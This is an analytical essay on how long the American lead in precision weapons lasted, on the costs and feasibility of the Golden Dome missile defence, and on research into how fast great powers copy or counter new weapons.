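Bloomgarden and Conetta compare how many 2,000-pound bombs it took to hit a target of 6,000 square feet. In the Second World War it took 9,000, in Vietnam 176, and in the Gulf 30 unguided bombs or a single laser-guided one. In practice the coalition used far more, which GAO calculated as an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. Cloud, smoke and even humidity interfered with the sensors, and pilots often attacked a target again because nobody could tell them whether they had already destroyed it. GAO also put the F-117's hit rate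 at between 41 and 60 per cent, while the Air Force claimed 80.

Biddle tested the usual explanations against the ground fighting. Bombing had not destroyed the Iraqi army beforehand, since about 2,000 tanks survived and at least 600 of them were in units that fought back. The Marines lost fewer tanks in their 1960s models than the Army did in its newest ones, which counts against the explanation that better tanks made the difference. Iraqi surrenders cannot fully explain the result either, because some units resisted. At the battle of 73 Easting, the Republican Guard fought and even counterattacked, but one American troop of 9 tanks and 12 armoured vehicles still destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes.

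Biddle concludes that the coalition's technology and Iraq's lack of skill multiplied each other's effects. The Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as piling sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which let the new weapons perform as well as they did on a test range. This explanation fits the evidence better than technology alone, although Biddle relies partly on computer simulations of one battle. Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, emphasizes Iraqi weakness even more and notes that the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, did not mention the enemy when asked why the war had gone so well. On either account, the war was poor evidence of what would happen against a competent army.

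### The revolution in military affairs

Many American officers and analysts saw the victory as the start of a "revolution in military affairs", in which the side with better information and more accurate weapons would win easily. In 1996 the political scientist Joseph Nye and Admiral William Owens argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the country best able to lead the information revolution would be the most powerful, and that this would be the United States for the foreseeable future. Serbia gave way in Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of bombing, and Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that this strengthened the belief that air power could largely win wars by itself. By 2002 official strategy was to keep American forces strong enough to dissuade anyone from trying to equal them.

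The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich had studied the new weapons for the Pentagon and agreed that a revolution was under way, but did not expect the United States to keep its lead. In "Cavalry to Computer", published in *The National Interest* in 1994, he surveyed as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century and found no prolonged monopoly in the previous two hundred years. Major powers that could afford a new technology and knew how to use it got it fairly quickly, and several early leaders later fell behind. France did much of the early work on submarines, for example, but Germany used them to far greater effect.

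Krepinevich called the Gulf War only a "precursor war", because American aircraft had dropped about as many laser-guided bombs in 1972. He compared it to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where massed British tanks first breached the German line but kept breaking down. He thought rivals might find it easy to compete because information technology was becoming cheaper, and that some would specialise rather than copy the whole American force.

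Krepinevich also gave the boosters' best argument, that short monopolies are "real and often decisive in war". Germany conquered France in six weeks in 1940 because it had worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together, although its opponents had roughly equal equipment. Krepinevich correctly predicted how the American lead would end, but he chose famous cases and gave no date, so readers could not tell from his survey whether the lead would last five years or thirty.

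### Hiding and insurgency

Weaker opponents could not copy the American battle network, so they tried to make their forces harder to find. In 1999 Serbian forces in Kosovo dispersed, hid their vehicles and built decoys, and NATO investigators later found far fewer wrecked tanks than pilots had claimed. One Serbian unit, which moved often and switched on its radar only briefly, shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with a missile designed around 1960.

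In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks, and about two thirds of the bombs and missiles they used were guided. But nearly 4,500 American service members had died in Iraq by the end of 2011, many of them from homemade roadside bombs. Perry had promised that American forces would be able to hit any target they could see, but insurgents living among civilians were very hard to pick out. In Afghanistan the Taliban lost power within weeks of the American-led attack in 2001, but they regained it in 2021.

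### China's area-denial forces

China had the money and industry to build a battle network of its own. In 1993, with the Gulf War in mind, President Jiang Zemin ordered the armed forces to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". When China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft-carrier groups to the area, and China could not track them. Three years later American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said this was a mistake, but Chinese leaders did not believe it. Chinese defence spending rose by at least 620 per cent in real terms between 1996 and 2015.

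CNAS describes a plan in which China would first learn to fight from a position of inferiority, then reach parity in guided weapons, and finally overtake the United States. CNAS acknowledges that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way, so the plan is partly inferred from what China built. Its main purpose was to deter American forces from coming to Taiwan's aid.

From about 2010 China deployed the DF-21D, a ballistic missile with a range of roughly 1,500 kilometres, designed to hit a moving aircraft carrier. The later DF-26 can reach the American bases on Guam, about 3,000 kilometres away. China also bought Russian air-defence missiles, built its own, and prepared to attack the satellites and communications that the American network depends on. Analysts call these area-denial forces. China copied precision strike as a countermeasure, to threaten the ships and bases the United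 States needs for its own precision strikes.

In 2015 RAND compared American and Chinese forces in a war over Taiwan. It found that China had been far behind in most respects in 1996 but would be level or ahead in several by 2017. For a 2023 study, CSIS, another American research institute, ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times. Taiwan, the United States and Japan usually defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The United States ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week.

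These studies depend on guesses about weapons that China has never used in war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that Chinese military studies of the 1991 Gulf War paid too little attention to how well the American troops were trained.

In November 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for a Third Offset. It centred on AI and autonomy, with machines helping people make decisions and fighting alongside them. The name fell out of use by about 2018, but the work continued. Doubleday (2019) reported in *DARPA advancing 'Assault Breaker II' to test technologies underpinning multi-domain operations* that the DARPA programme was aimed at Russian and Chinese area-denial forces. Perry had started with a lead in electronics that the Soviet Union could not match, but his successors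 had no comparable lead in AI, which China was already pursuing.

### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of what happens when both sides have guided weapons. In the summer of 2022, Ukraine used American satellite-guided rockets to destroy Russian ammunition depots far behind the front. Russia moved its depots farther back and split them up, then began jamming the rockets' guidance.

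A satellite-guided shell works out its position from radio signals sent from about 20,000 kilometres up, which are so faint when they arrive that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out. The shell then has to rely on its own motion sensors, which drift, so it may land too far from its target to damage it. Excalibur, one such artillery shell, cost about $100,000 a round. Daniel Patt, an American defence analyst, told Congress in March 2024 that it hit its target 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 per cent six weeks later. Ukrainian assessments reported by The Washington Post that May also put the success rate below 10 per cent, but described a decline over months.

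The Russian and Ukrainian armies both turned to small drones that a pilot steers using the drone's camera. Many cost a few hundred dollars. Each side jammed the other's radio links, and in 2024 Russia began to use drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukraine soon copied them. A new design could lose much of its value within weeks or months.

Cheap guided weapons also let Ukraine attack forces it could not match. With almost no navy, it used missiles and unmanned boats to drive Russia's fleet from the western Black Sea. In June 2025 it smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack several long-range bomber bases. Yemen's Houthi movement has attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles since late 2023.

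Neither side in Ukraine has been able to repeat the rapid offensive of the 1991 Gulf War, which precision weapons made possible when only the American-led coalition had them in quantity. Both sides in Ukraine have them in quantity, and the weapons have mostly helped the defenders. Drones watch the front almost constantly, so any large group of tanks quickly comes under attack.

### Missile stocks in 2025 and 2026

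Precision strike still works extremely well against opponents with weaker air defences. In June 2025 Israel gained control of the air over much of Iran within days, and American bombers then attacked Iran's underground nuclear sites without losing an aircraft. The problem was the supply of defensive missiles. The United States used more than 100 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, to help defend Israel during the twelve-day war.

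The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) gives CSIS estimates of what American forces used in 39 days:

| Weapon | Used | Share of pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD interceptors | 190–290 | 53–81% |
| Patriot interceptors | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | at least 1,000 | about a third |

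The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) expects the most depleted stocks to take three years or more to replace. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that the Iran war had cost $33.4 billion by the end of June, two thirds of it for munitions, and confirmed a shortfall that President Trump had denied (Al-Monitor, *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall*, 2026).

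Reports differ on how serious the shortage is. CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles* (2026) attributed that claim to sources, but it is hard to reconcile with the Tomahawk estimate unless they meant other missiles. Analysts told ABC News that the United States could still fight a full-scale war with Iran (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026)). In November, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) judged some stocks to be in good shape and a few critically short. The interceptors fired at Iran are the same types that protect American forces and allies in the western Pacific, so a war against a regional power has left the United States weaker against China for several years to come.

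### How long the edge lasted

The United States could defeat any other country's conventional forces with few losses from 1991 until about 2010, when China's new missiles began to make the western Pacific much more dangerous for American forces. The advantage has lasted longer against regional powers. The "40-year advantage" claimed in the Pentagon speech is counted from the 1970s, long before the weapons had been proven in a major war.

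The American lead in precision weapons lasted far longer than the leads from the dreadnought or the atomic bomb. About 28 years passed between Assault Breaker's last test and China's deployment of the DF-21D. GPS became fully operational in 1995, and China completed its worldwide equivalent in 2020. A battle network was harder to copy than a ship because it needed satellites, radars, software and trained crews that worked together, and at first it was extremely expensive.

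Technology, training and Iraqi mistakes together explain why the United States beat Iraq with so few losses in 1991. But the American lead lasted two decades because of its rivals' economic and political weakness, not because of the technology itself. The Soviet Union understood the new weapons by the early 1980s and had the engineers to build many of them, but its economy never exceeded about 40 per cent of the size of America's, and the state collapsed ten months after the Gulf War. Russia then cut military spending so deeply that it did not use modern long-range cruise missiles in combat until 2015, in Syria. China was still too poor in 1991 to take the Soviet Union's place. By 2017 its economy was about 63 per cent of the size of America's, a higher proportion than the Soviet economy ever reached.

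## Missile defence since 2002 and the Golden Dome programme

In June 2002 President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty, which had limited American and Russian missile defences for thirty years. He said the country urgently needed protection from missiles that North Korea, Iran and Iraq might build. The system he ordered was much smaller than the one Reagan had wanted, and nobody expected it to stop a full Russian attack. The law allowed only a defence against a "limited" attack until Congress removed that word in 2016.

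### The interceptors in Alaska and California

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD) has 40 interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California. Each carries a vehicle about 1.4 metres long that steers into the path of a warhead in space and destroys it by collision, without the nuclear explosion that Safeguard relied on. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, Bush planned 44 interceptors, and the Obama administration cut the number to 30 before restoring it to 44 in 2013.

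Bush wanted GMD in service by 2004, so the Pentagon exempted it from the usual rule that a weapon must pass its tests before the government buys it. The American Physical Society (APS) found that most of the interceptors went into their silos before their design had hit a target. GMD has since hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, and the tests were much easier than a war would be. In every successful test, the sun lit the target against a dark background. When there were decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile.

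If GMD did as well in war as in its tests, and each shot were independent, four interceptors would all miss a warhead about 4 per cent of the time. But its operators would have to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead, so its 44 interceptors are enough for only about eleven objects. A single North Korean missile with ten convincing decoys could use up the whole stock. The Pentagon's testing office says GMD can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, and the APS accepts that it may have some value against such an attack.

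The American Physical Society puts the cost of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system at around $90 billion, including a new interceptor due in 2028. The Pentagon expects to pay $18 billion for 31 of these interceptors, or more than half a billion dollars each. Ten of them are for tests.

### What Trump ordered and what the Pentagon is building

On 27 January 2025, a week after returning to office, President Donald Trump ordered a far more ambitious shield, which the administration soon named Golden Dome. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space* (2025) summarises its intended targets as ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles "from peer, near peer, and rogue adversaries". The "peer" adversaries are mainly Russia and China. The order also called for large numbers of interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines were still burning.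 Trump put the price at $175 billion and expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term" (January 2029), according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

The Pentagon's plan is now more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to Liang (2026), *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*. A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing weapons and sensors. The second, due in 2035, depends on new technology, including beam weapons. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack has more in common with Safeguard than with Reagan's SDI, because it preserves the ability to retaliate.

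Twelve companies are competing to build the space-based interceptors. By August 2026 all had passed the first of four milestones, which involved ground tests of components. For the second, they must show that they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that succeeds and another $40 million to the first. Flight tests begin in 2027, and the prizes could total $3.2 billion. In July the Pentagon also ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*).

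The first large tests of the whole system checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details.

The programme's funding is less certain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million through the normal budget and $17.1 billion through a separate one-off bill, which the Senate's Republican leader thought unlikely to pass. Minadeo (2026) reported in *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* that Senate appropriators had instead proposed adding $9.4 billion to the normal budget and had demanded an independent cost estimate. Holmes said the programme was still on course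 for 2028, although Guetlein had warned in August that the funding dispute put it at risk.

### How many interceptors it takes

Interceptors in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so the number a defender needs depends on how far each one can fly before an attacking missile's engines stop.

The APS calculated how many satellites carrying interceptors would be needed against two North Korean missiles. One of them, the Hwasong-15, uses liquid fuel and burns for 289 seconds. Sensors need about 65 seconds to detect it and determine its course, and an interceptor has to hit it within 285 seconds of launch, which leaves 220 seconds for the interceptor's flight. An interceptor with a top speed of 4 kilometres a second can reach a missile about 1,000 kilometres away in that time. A circle of that radius covers roughly 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so nearly all the satellites are out of range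 at any moment. The APS concluded that at least 400 would be needed to guarantee that one was always in range.

The Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for only about 170 seconds. An interceptor would have 120 seconds to reach it instead of 220, and would spend about 40 of those seconds accelerating. The shorter time roughly halves the interceptor's reach and cuts the area it can cover to a quarter, so the defender needs four times as many satellites.

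The numbers rise further if several missiles take off together. Fresh satellites move into place about every 200 seconds, so the same constellation could deal with one missile after another, but an attacker has no reason to oblige. The APS estimates for missiles launched together are:

| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
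| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These estimates assume that every interceptor works and that the system is not meant to protect Alaska or cities in the far north of the other states.

The APS estimated that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to build and launch. Each extra Hwasong-15 would therefore require the United States to spend another $10 billion to $18 billion. North Korea would spend perhaps $20 million on the missile, a figure the APS took from the American Minuteman III. Even if the interceptors cost a tenth as much and the missile twice as much, the system would still fail Nitze's test, which requires that stopping an extra missile cost less than building it.

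FPRI used a simpler model that is more favourable to the defence. It assumed that interceptors reach full speed instantly, and it used the average number in range instead of requiring enough to be in range at every moment. FPRI found that if interceptors launch 30 seconds after the missiles, about 27,000 could cover the 110 missiles in China's densest silo field. Only about 2,600 could cover 34 of Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, because it burns for longer and takes time to release its warheads. But the model counts interceptions up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when the missile may already have released most of its warheads.

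### Why the cost estimates differ so widely

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of government programmes for Congress. Its *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, more than double an estimate CBO made the year before. The system would have one layer of interceptors in space and three on the ground or at sea.

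| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2025 | $175 billion | A complete system by January 2029 |
| Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | About ten years |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | Twenty years, with space-based interceptors for ten missiles at once |
| High independent estimate | $3.6 trillion | Twenty years of a more expansive system |

Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites the highest of these figures and also mentions an analysis in which the space-based interceptors alone could cost more than $6 trillion.

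Most of the difference comes from the satellites. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, CBO assumed 7,800 of them, enough to fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles. They would have to orbit so low that drag from the thin air would bring them down after about five years. The United States would therefore have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year, and about 30,000 satellites over twenty years, at an average of $22 million each.

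The Pentagon's shorter time frame explains only part of the gap. Over ten years, the satellites in CBO's estimate (the first 7,800 and one full set of replacements) would cost about $340 billion, nearly twice Guetlein's figure for the whole of Golden Dome. CBO suggests that the Pentagon is planning a smaller system, paying for some of it from other budgets, or both. Guetlein says outsiders do not understand his design, but the Pentagon has kept most of it secret and, according to a CBO official quoted by Liang, refused to brief CBO on it.

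CBO's estimate may even be too low for the threat it assumes. The APS estimates that firing one shot at each of ten slow-burning missiles would require 5,500 interceptors, so two shots at each would require about 11,000. FPRI suspects that CBO reached a lower number by assuming that interceptors could be fired about 15 seconds after a missile's launch. That would leave people no time to decide whether to fire, and the system might attack a peaceful space rocket by mistake.

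### The case for building it anyway

Supporters argue that the technology has changed since Brilliant Pebbles. SpaceX now has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, which shows that a company can build and replace a constellation of the size CBO envisages. The APS estimates that commercial launches have also become about twenty times cheaper.

The more each interceptor costs, the smaller the share of the total that cheaper launches would save. FPRI assumed that each interceptor would cost only $1.3 million, which it calls unlikely, and that launches would cost about $4,200 a kilogram. At those prices the 27,000 interceptors aimed at the Chinese silos would cost $118 billion, most of it for launches. At the $500 a kilogram that CBO expects from the next generation of rockets, the total would drop to about $45 billion. But CBO estimates that launches make up less than 5 per cent of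 the cost of the space layer, because the satellites are so expensive. CBO's price for the satellites is closer than FPRI's to what the Pentagon has paid for similar hardware, such as the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor that costs almost $30 million.

Better sensors would help more reliably because they would give the interceptor more time to fly. In FPRI's model, firing interceptors 15 seconds after a missile launch instead of 45 reduces the number of interceptors needed against missiles from the Chinese silos by about 30 per cent.

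The strongest argument for Golden Dome is that even an imperfect defence could be worthwhile. With perhaps a million lives at stake for each warhead, a system that stopped five out of ten North Korean missiles might save several million people. An attacker who could not tell which missiles would get through might also hesitate to fire a few as a threat. The Heritage Foundation's *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* goes further and calls for a defence against all of America's adversaries that would rank with its nuclear deterrent. The figures offer little support for that goal, since CBO says that Russia or China could use their existing forces to overwhelm the $1.2 trillion system whose cost it estimated.

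The APS also points out that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but rivals start reacting to it immediately.

### How Russia and China have responded

Russia reacted to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by abandoning START II, an arms treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. In May 2025 Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement. Neither government seems to believe American assurances that the defences are only for rogue states, and Trump's order contradicted those assurances by naming peer adversaries.

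President Vladimir Putin presented Russia's new weapons in a speech in March 2018 and described them as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, entered service in December 2019. GMD interceptors work only in space, so they cannot hit it there. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly around American defences at low altitude, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid them. Russia announced successful tests of both in October 2025. The Sarmat ballistic missile has enough range to reach the United States over the South Pole, where American radars are sparse. It had its second successful test in May 2026.

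Some of these weapons had origins other than GMD. The Soviet Union had tested a gliding warhead in 1990, and Russia needed the Sarmat to replace an ageing Soviet missile whatever the United States did. Burevestnik and Poseidon are harder to explain without missile defence, because Russia already has many ordinary ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Both bring prestige, but they make most sense as insurance against a much better American defence in future, since GMD's 44 interceptors could never have stopped Russia's existing missiles.

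China has mainly built more weapons. In 2021 researchers found that it was digging more than 300 new missile silos, and that summer it tested a glider that flew partway round the world in orbit before descending. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. In 2019 James Miller, a former Pentagon official, predicted that the Chinese arsenal would "grow substantially" if the United States added hundreds of ship-based interceptors to its national defence. The APS notes that these interceptors could outnumber the Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike.

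Miller's prediction came true, but missile defence was probably not the only cause. More silos make it harder for the United States to destroy China's missiles on the ground, whether or not it has missile defences, and a larger arsenal would help China deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan. The orbital test is clearer evidence of a response to missile defence, because a weapon that can approach from any direction is most useful against an enemy whose radars and interceptors face north.

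Both countries could also defeat space-based interceptors without adding warheads. A study from the 1980s suggested that a solid-fuelled missile could finish burning in 60 seconds if it carried up to a fifth less payload. An interceptor fired 45 seconds after the missile's launch would then have only 15 seconds to reach it before it burned out. In 2017 Russia tested a missile whose warheads each had their own small rocket, so that hitting one would not destroy the rest.

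An adversary could also attack the satellites. Russia and China have both tested missiles that can destroy satellites, and Russia has deployed lasers to blind them. American officials say Russia is also developing a nuclear weapon for low orbit, where an explosion could disable satellites over a wide area. Golden Dome's interceptors would be obvious targets, but most of these programmes began before Golden Dome, when American forces already depended on satellites to find targets and guide weapons.

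## How fast great powers copy or counter each other's weapons: the comparative research

Rivals have matched some important new weapons in under a year and others only after decades. The table gives the lag for seven innovations since 1906.

| Innovation | First holder | Date shown | Rival's match | Lag | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Britain | December 1906 | Germany's *Nassau*, October 1909 | 34 months | Mines, torpedoes and submarines |
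| Radar-directed air defence | Britain | Summer 1940 | Germany links radar to fighters and guns, about 1941 | About 9 months | Bombing at night |
| Fission bomb | United States | July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 49 months | A large army in Europe, later second-strike capability |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | November 1952 | Soviet two-stage test, November 1955 | About 3 years | Second-strike capability |
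| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union | August 1957 | American Atlas, November 1958 | 15 months | Bombers on alert, then missile submarines |
| Multiple warheads | United States | 1970 | Soviet missiles, about 1975 | About 5 years | Missile submarines |
| Stealth aircraft | United States | 1983 (F-117), 2005 (F-22) | China's J-20, 2017 | 34 or 12 years | Low-frequency radar and linked air defences |

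A rival counts as having matched a weapon when it has its first comparable working example, even if it has fewer or the quality is lower. The dates used are entry into service for the dreadnought, multiple warheads and stealth aircraft, tests for the bombs, and first full-range flights for the intercontinental missile. Germany already had better radar sets than Britain, so the nine months for radar is instead Brow's estimate of how long Britain's better system for using radar gave it an advantage.

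Other reasonable definitions would change these figures. Requiring turbines would lengthen the dreadnought lag to more than five years, because Germany had no turbine battleship until 1912. Counting the *Sloika* as a hydrogen bomb would cut the lag for that weapon to nine months. The F-22 is a closer equivalent of the J-20 than the F-117, which could attack only ground targets.

The median lag is about three years, but seven famous cases cannot establish a rule, and four of them come from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The table also leaves out weapons that nobody has matched, which makes the usual lag look shorter than it is. In 2019, thirty years after the American B-2 stealth bomber first flew, no other country had one like it.

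### Money and organisation

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by competition between states, expect armed forces to copy the strongest quickly because falling behind is dangerous. In a review of the 2003 book *The Diffusion of Military Technology and Ideas*, Biddle notes that policymakers worried about technology transfer tend to think the same way. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to explain why copying is often slow or incomplete.

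According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. A state that can pay for the innovation and reorganise to use it will probably adopt it. One that cannot do both may ally itself with the leader, look for a countermeasure or drop out of the competition.

Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive but demanded relatively little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the great powers and everyone else. They have since become cheaper as knowledge has spread, and a state can build up a nuclear programme gradually and still end with something powerful. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs little but was a difficult change for established groups with their own methods. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli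 disputed this part of the theory in a 2014 article and again in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

Aircraft carriers are difficult on both counts. Besides the ship, a navy needs pilots who can land on a moving deck, crews who can refuel and rearm dozens of aircraft in a confined space, and escort ships. Several navies acquired carriers after the Second World War without learning to fight the way the American and Japanese fleets had in the Pacific. Thailand, for example, bought a new carrier from Spain in 1997 and stopped flying jets from it within ten years. Most countries that worried about American carriers bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead.

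Armies, too, can own a weapon without being able to use it well. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) found that developing countries commonly had trouble fitting new equipment into their command structures, tactics, training and support. Krepinevich's article in The National Interest estimated that recent transitions from one way of fighting to another took ten to twenty years, several times the median lag in the table. A rival may therefore have its first working example of a weapon long before that weapon threatens the leader.

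Horowitz's theory is better at explaining who will adopt an innovation than how long they will take. An outsider can estimate what a carrier costs much more easily than they can predict how well a navy will adapt to it.

### The case that copying has become harder

In a 1999 article on military innovation and its spread, Emily Goldman and Richard Andres argued that computers and software were easier to copy than industrial-era weapons because they "do not require a huge industrial capacity to exploit". If so, more states can compete in information technology, and the leader keeps its advantage for less time than with innovations that depend on vast factories, which few states have.

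In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have become so complex that copying the best ones is much harder now than it was before the First World War, despite global trade and computer hacking.

Their argument begins with the number of parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A machine with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts that could interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. In most pairs, the two parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software adds to the problem. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

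Stealth aircraft also require very small tolerances. Three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could make one visible to radar. The F-117's shape was so bad for flying that the aircraft "could not even taxi straight" without its control software, which took dozens of people more than twenty years to develop.

A country therefore needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, factories and trained people required to use foreign designs. In the early twentieth century, civilian industry could supply much of this. Rolls-Royce, for example, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Modern weapons need equipment and skills that few civilian firms have. Soviet spies obtained information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough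 to produce them. The Soviet Union got around this problem in the early 1980s by illegally buying better machines from a Japanese company.

Even a country with the right factories may lack tacit knowledge, the practical experience that engineers cannot fully write down. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States failed repeatedly to reproduce Fogbank, a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. A 2017 estimate put the cost of restarting F-22 production, which had stopped only six years earlier, at $10 billion. Stolen blueprints are even less useful to a rival because its engineers never worked on the original weapon.

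### The battleship and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli tested the argument by comparing Germany's response to the dreadnought with China's attempt to match the F-22. The F-22 is a "fifth-generation" fighter, which combines stealth, advanced sensors, and engines that can keep it above the speed of sound without burning extra fuel in the exhaust.

Gilli and Gilli put the German lag at three to five years, although Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships and Tirpitz had held back research on turbines and long-range gunnery. Krupp's experience with steel helped it produce better armour than Britain's, and Germany's chemical industry developed good propellants for the guns. By their figures, German ships hit with 2.3 per cent of the shells they fired at Jutland, and British ships with 2.45 per cent.

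China seemed to have much more help. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. It obtained the wreck of the F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999, worked with Western aerospace firms and learned to assemble Russian fighters. The scientific principles of stealth were also public. In 1962 a Soviet physicist had published a method of reducing radar reflections, as Gilli and Gilli point out in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019).

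But the J-20 took about twenty years from the start of the programme to its entry into service in 2017, as long as the F-22 had taken. Small wings near its nose made it easier to detect, and its engines were too weak. China spent about $22 billion on military aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, and the engine it intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates that a J-20 cost $100–120 million and an F-22 $143 million. These figures imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, more than the 14 to 20 per cent they calculate but still modest for an aircraft they consider inferior.

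The comparison has a serious weakness, because Germany and China differed in more than the complexity of what they were copying. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers. When China began work on the J-20 in the late 1990s, it had only built combat aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Part of China's longer lag must reflect how far behind it started.

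Japan provides some evidence that complexity matters even for a rich country. It developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16 in the 1980s and 1990s, with American help. The F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce. But Japan built fewer than a hundred, and a short production run makes any aircraft expensive.

### Replies and objections

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *International Security*, which had published it. *Correspondence* (2019) contains their letters and a reply from Gilli and Gilli. Gilli and Gilli restated their position that December in *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (2019). They accepted that NATO's concerns about losing its technological lead were real, but argued that its rivals faced greater difficulties, especially in building ships and aircraft able to survive against a capable enemy.

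Horowitz's work on carriers suggests that a rival may not need to copy a weapon to reduce its value, which is an important limit on the thesis. In a 2019 interview with Franz-Stefan Gady, Mauro Gilli accepted that missiles are often far cheaper than the ships they threaten. An anti-ship missile might cost around a million dollars, while the newest American carrier cost more than $13 billion. But he said the United States can also force its rivals to spend heavily on defences, as it did to the Soviet Union with the B-1 bomber. He added that China would not be building its own carriers and fighters if it thought missiles were enough. This is a fair point about a country that wants to project power far from home, but it matters less for Taiwan, where China mainly needs to keep American forces away.

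The two researchers most often met the objection that a determined government will manage to copy a rival's weapon. They answered that some skills take decades to learn, however determined the government is. The Soviet atomic bomb supports both views, because Stalin's determination sped up the project but it still took four years after Hiroshima.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of every other country. Gilli and Gilli answered that being second may be of little use in stealth, because a small defect can expose an aircraft to the other side's radar. Their answer is convincing for a duel between two fighters. In a larger war, inferior aircraft can still be useful if there are enough of them, or if they fight close to their own radars and missile bases.

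### China's stealth aircraft since 2019

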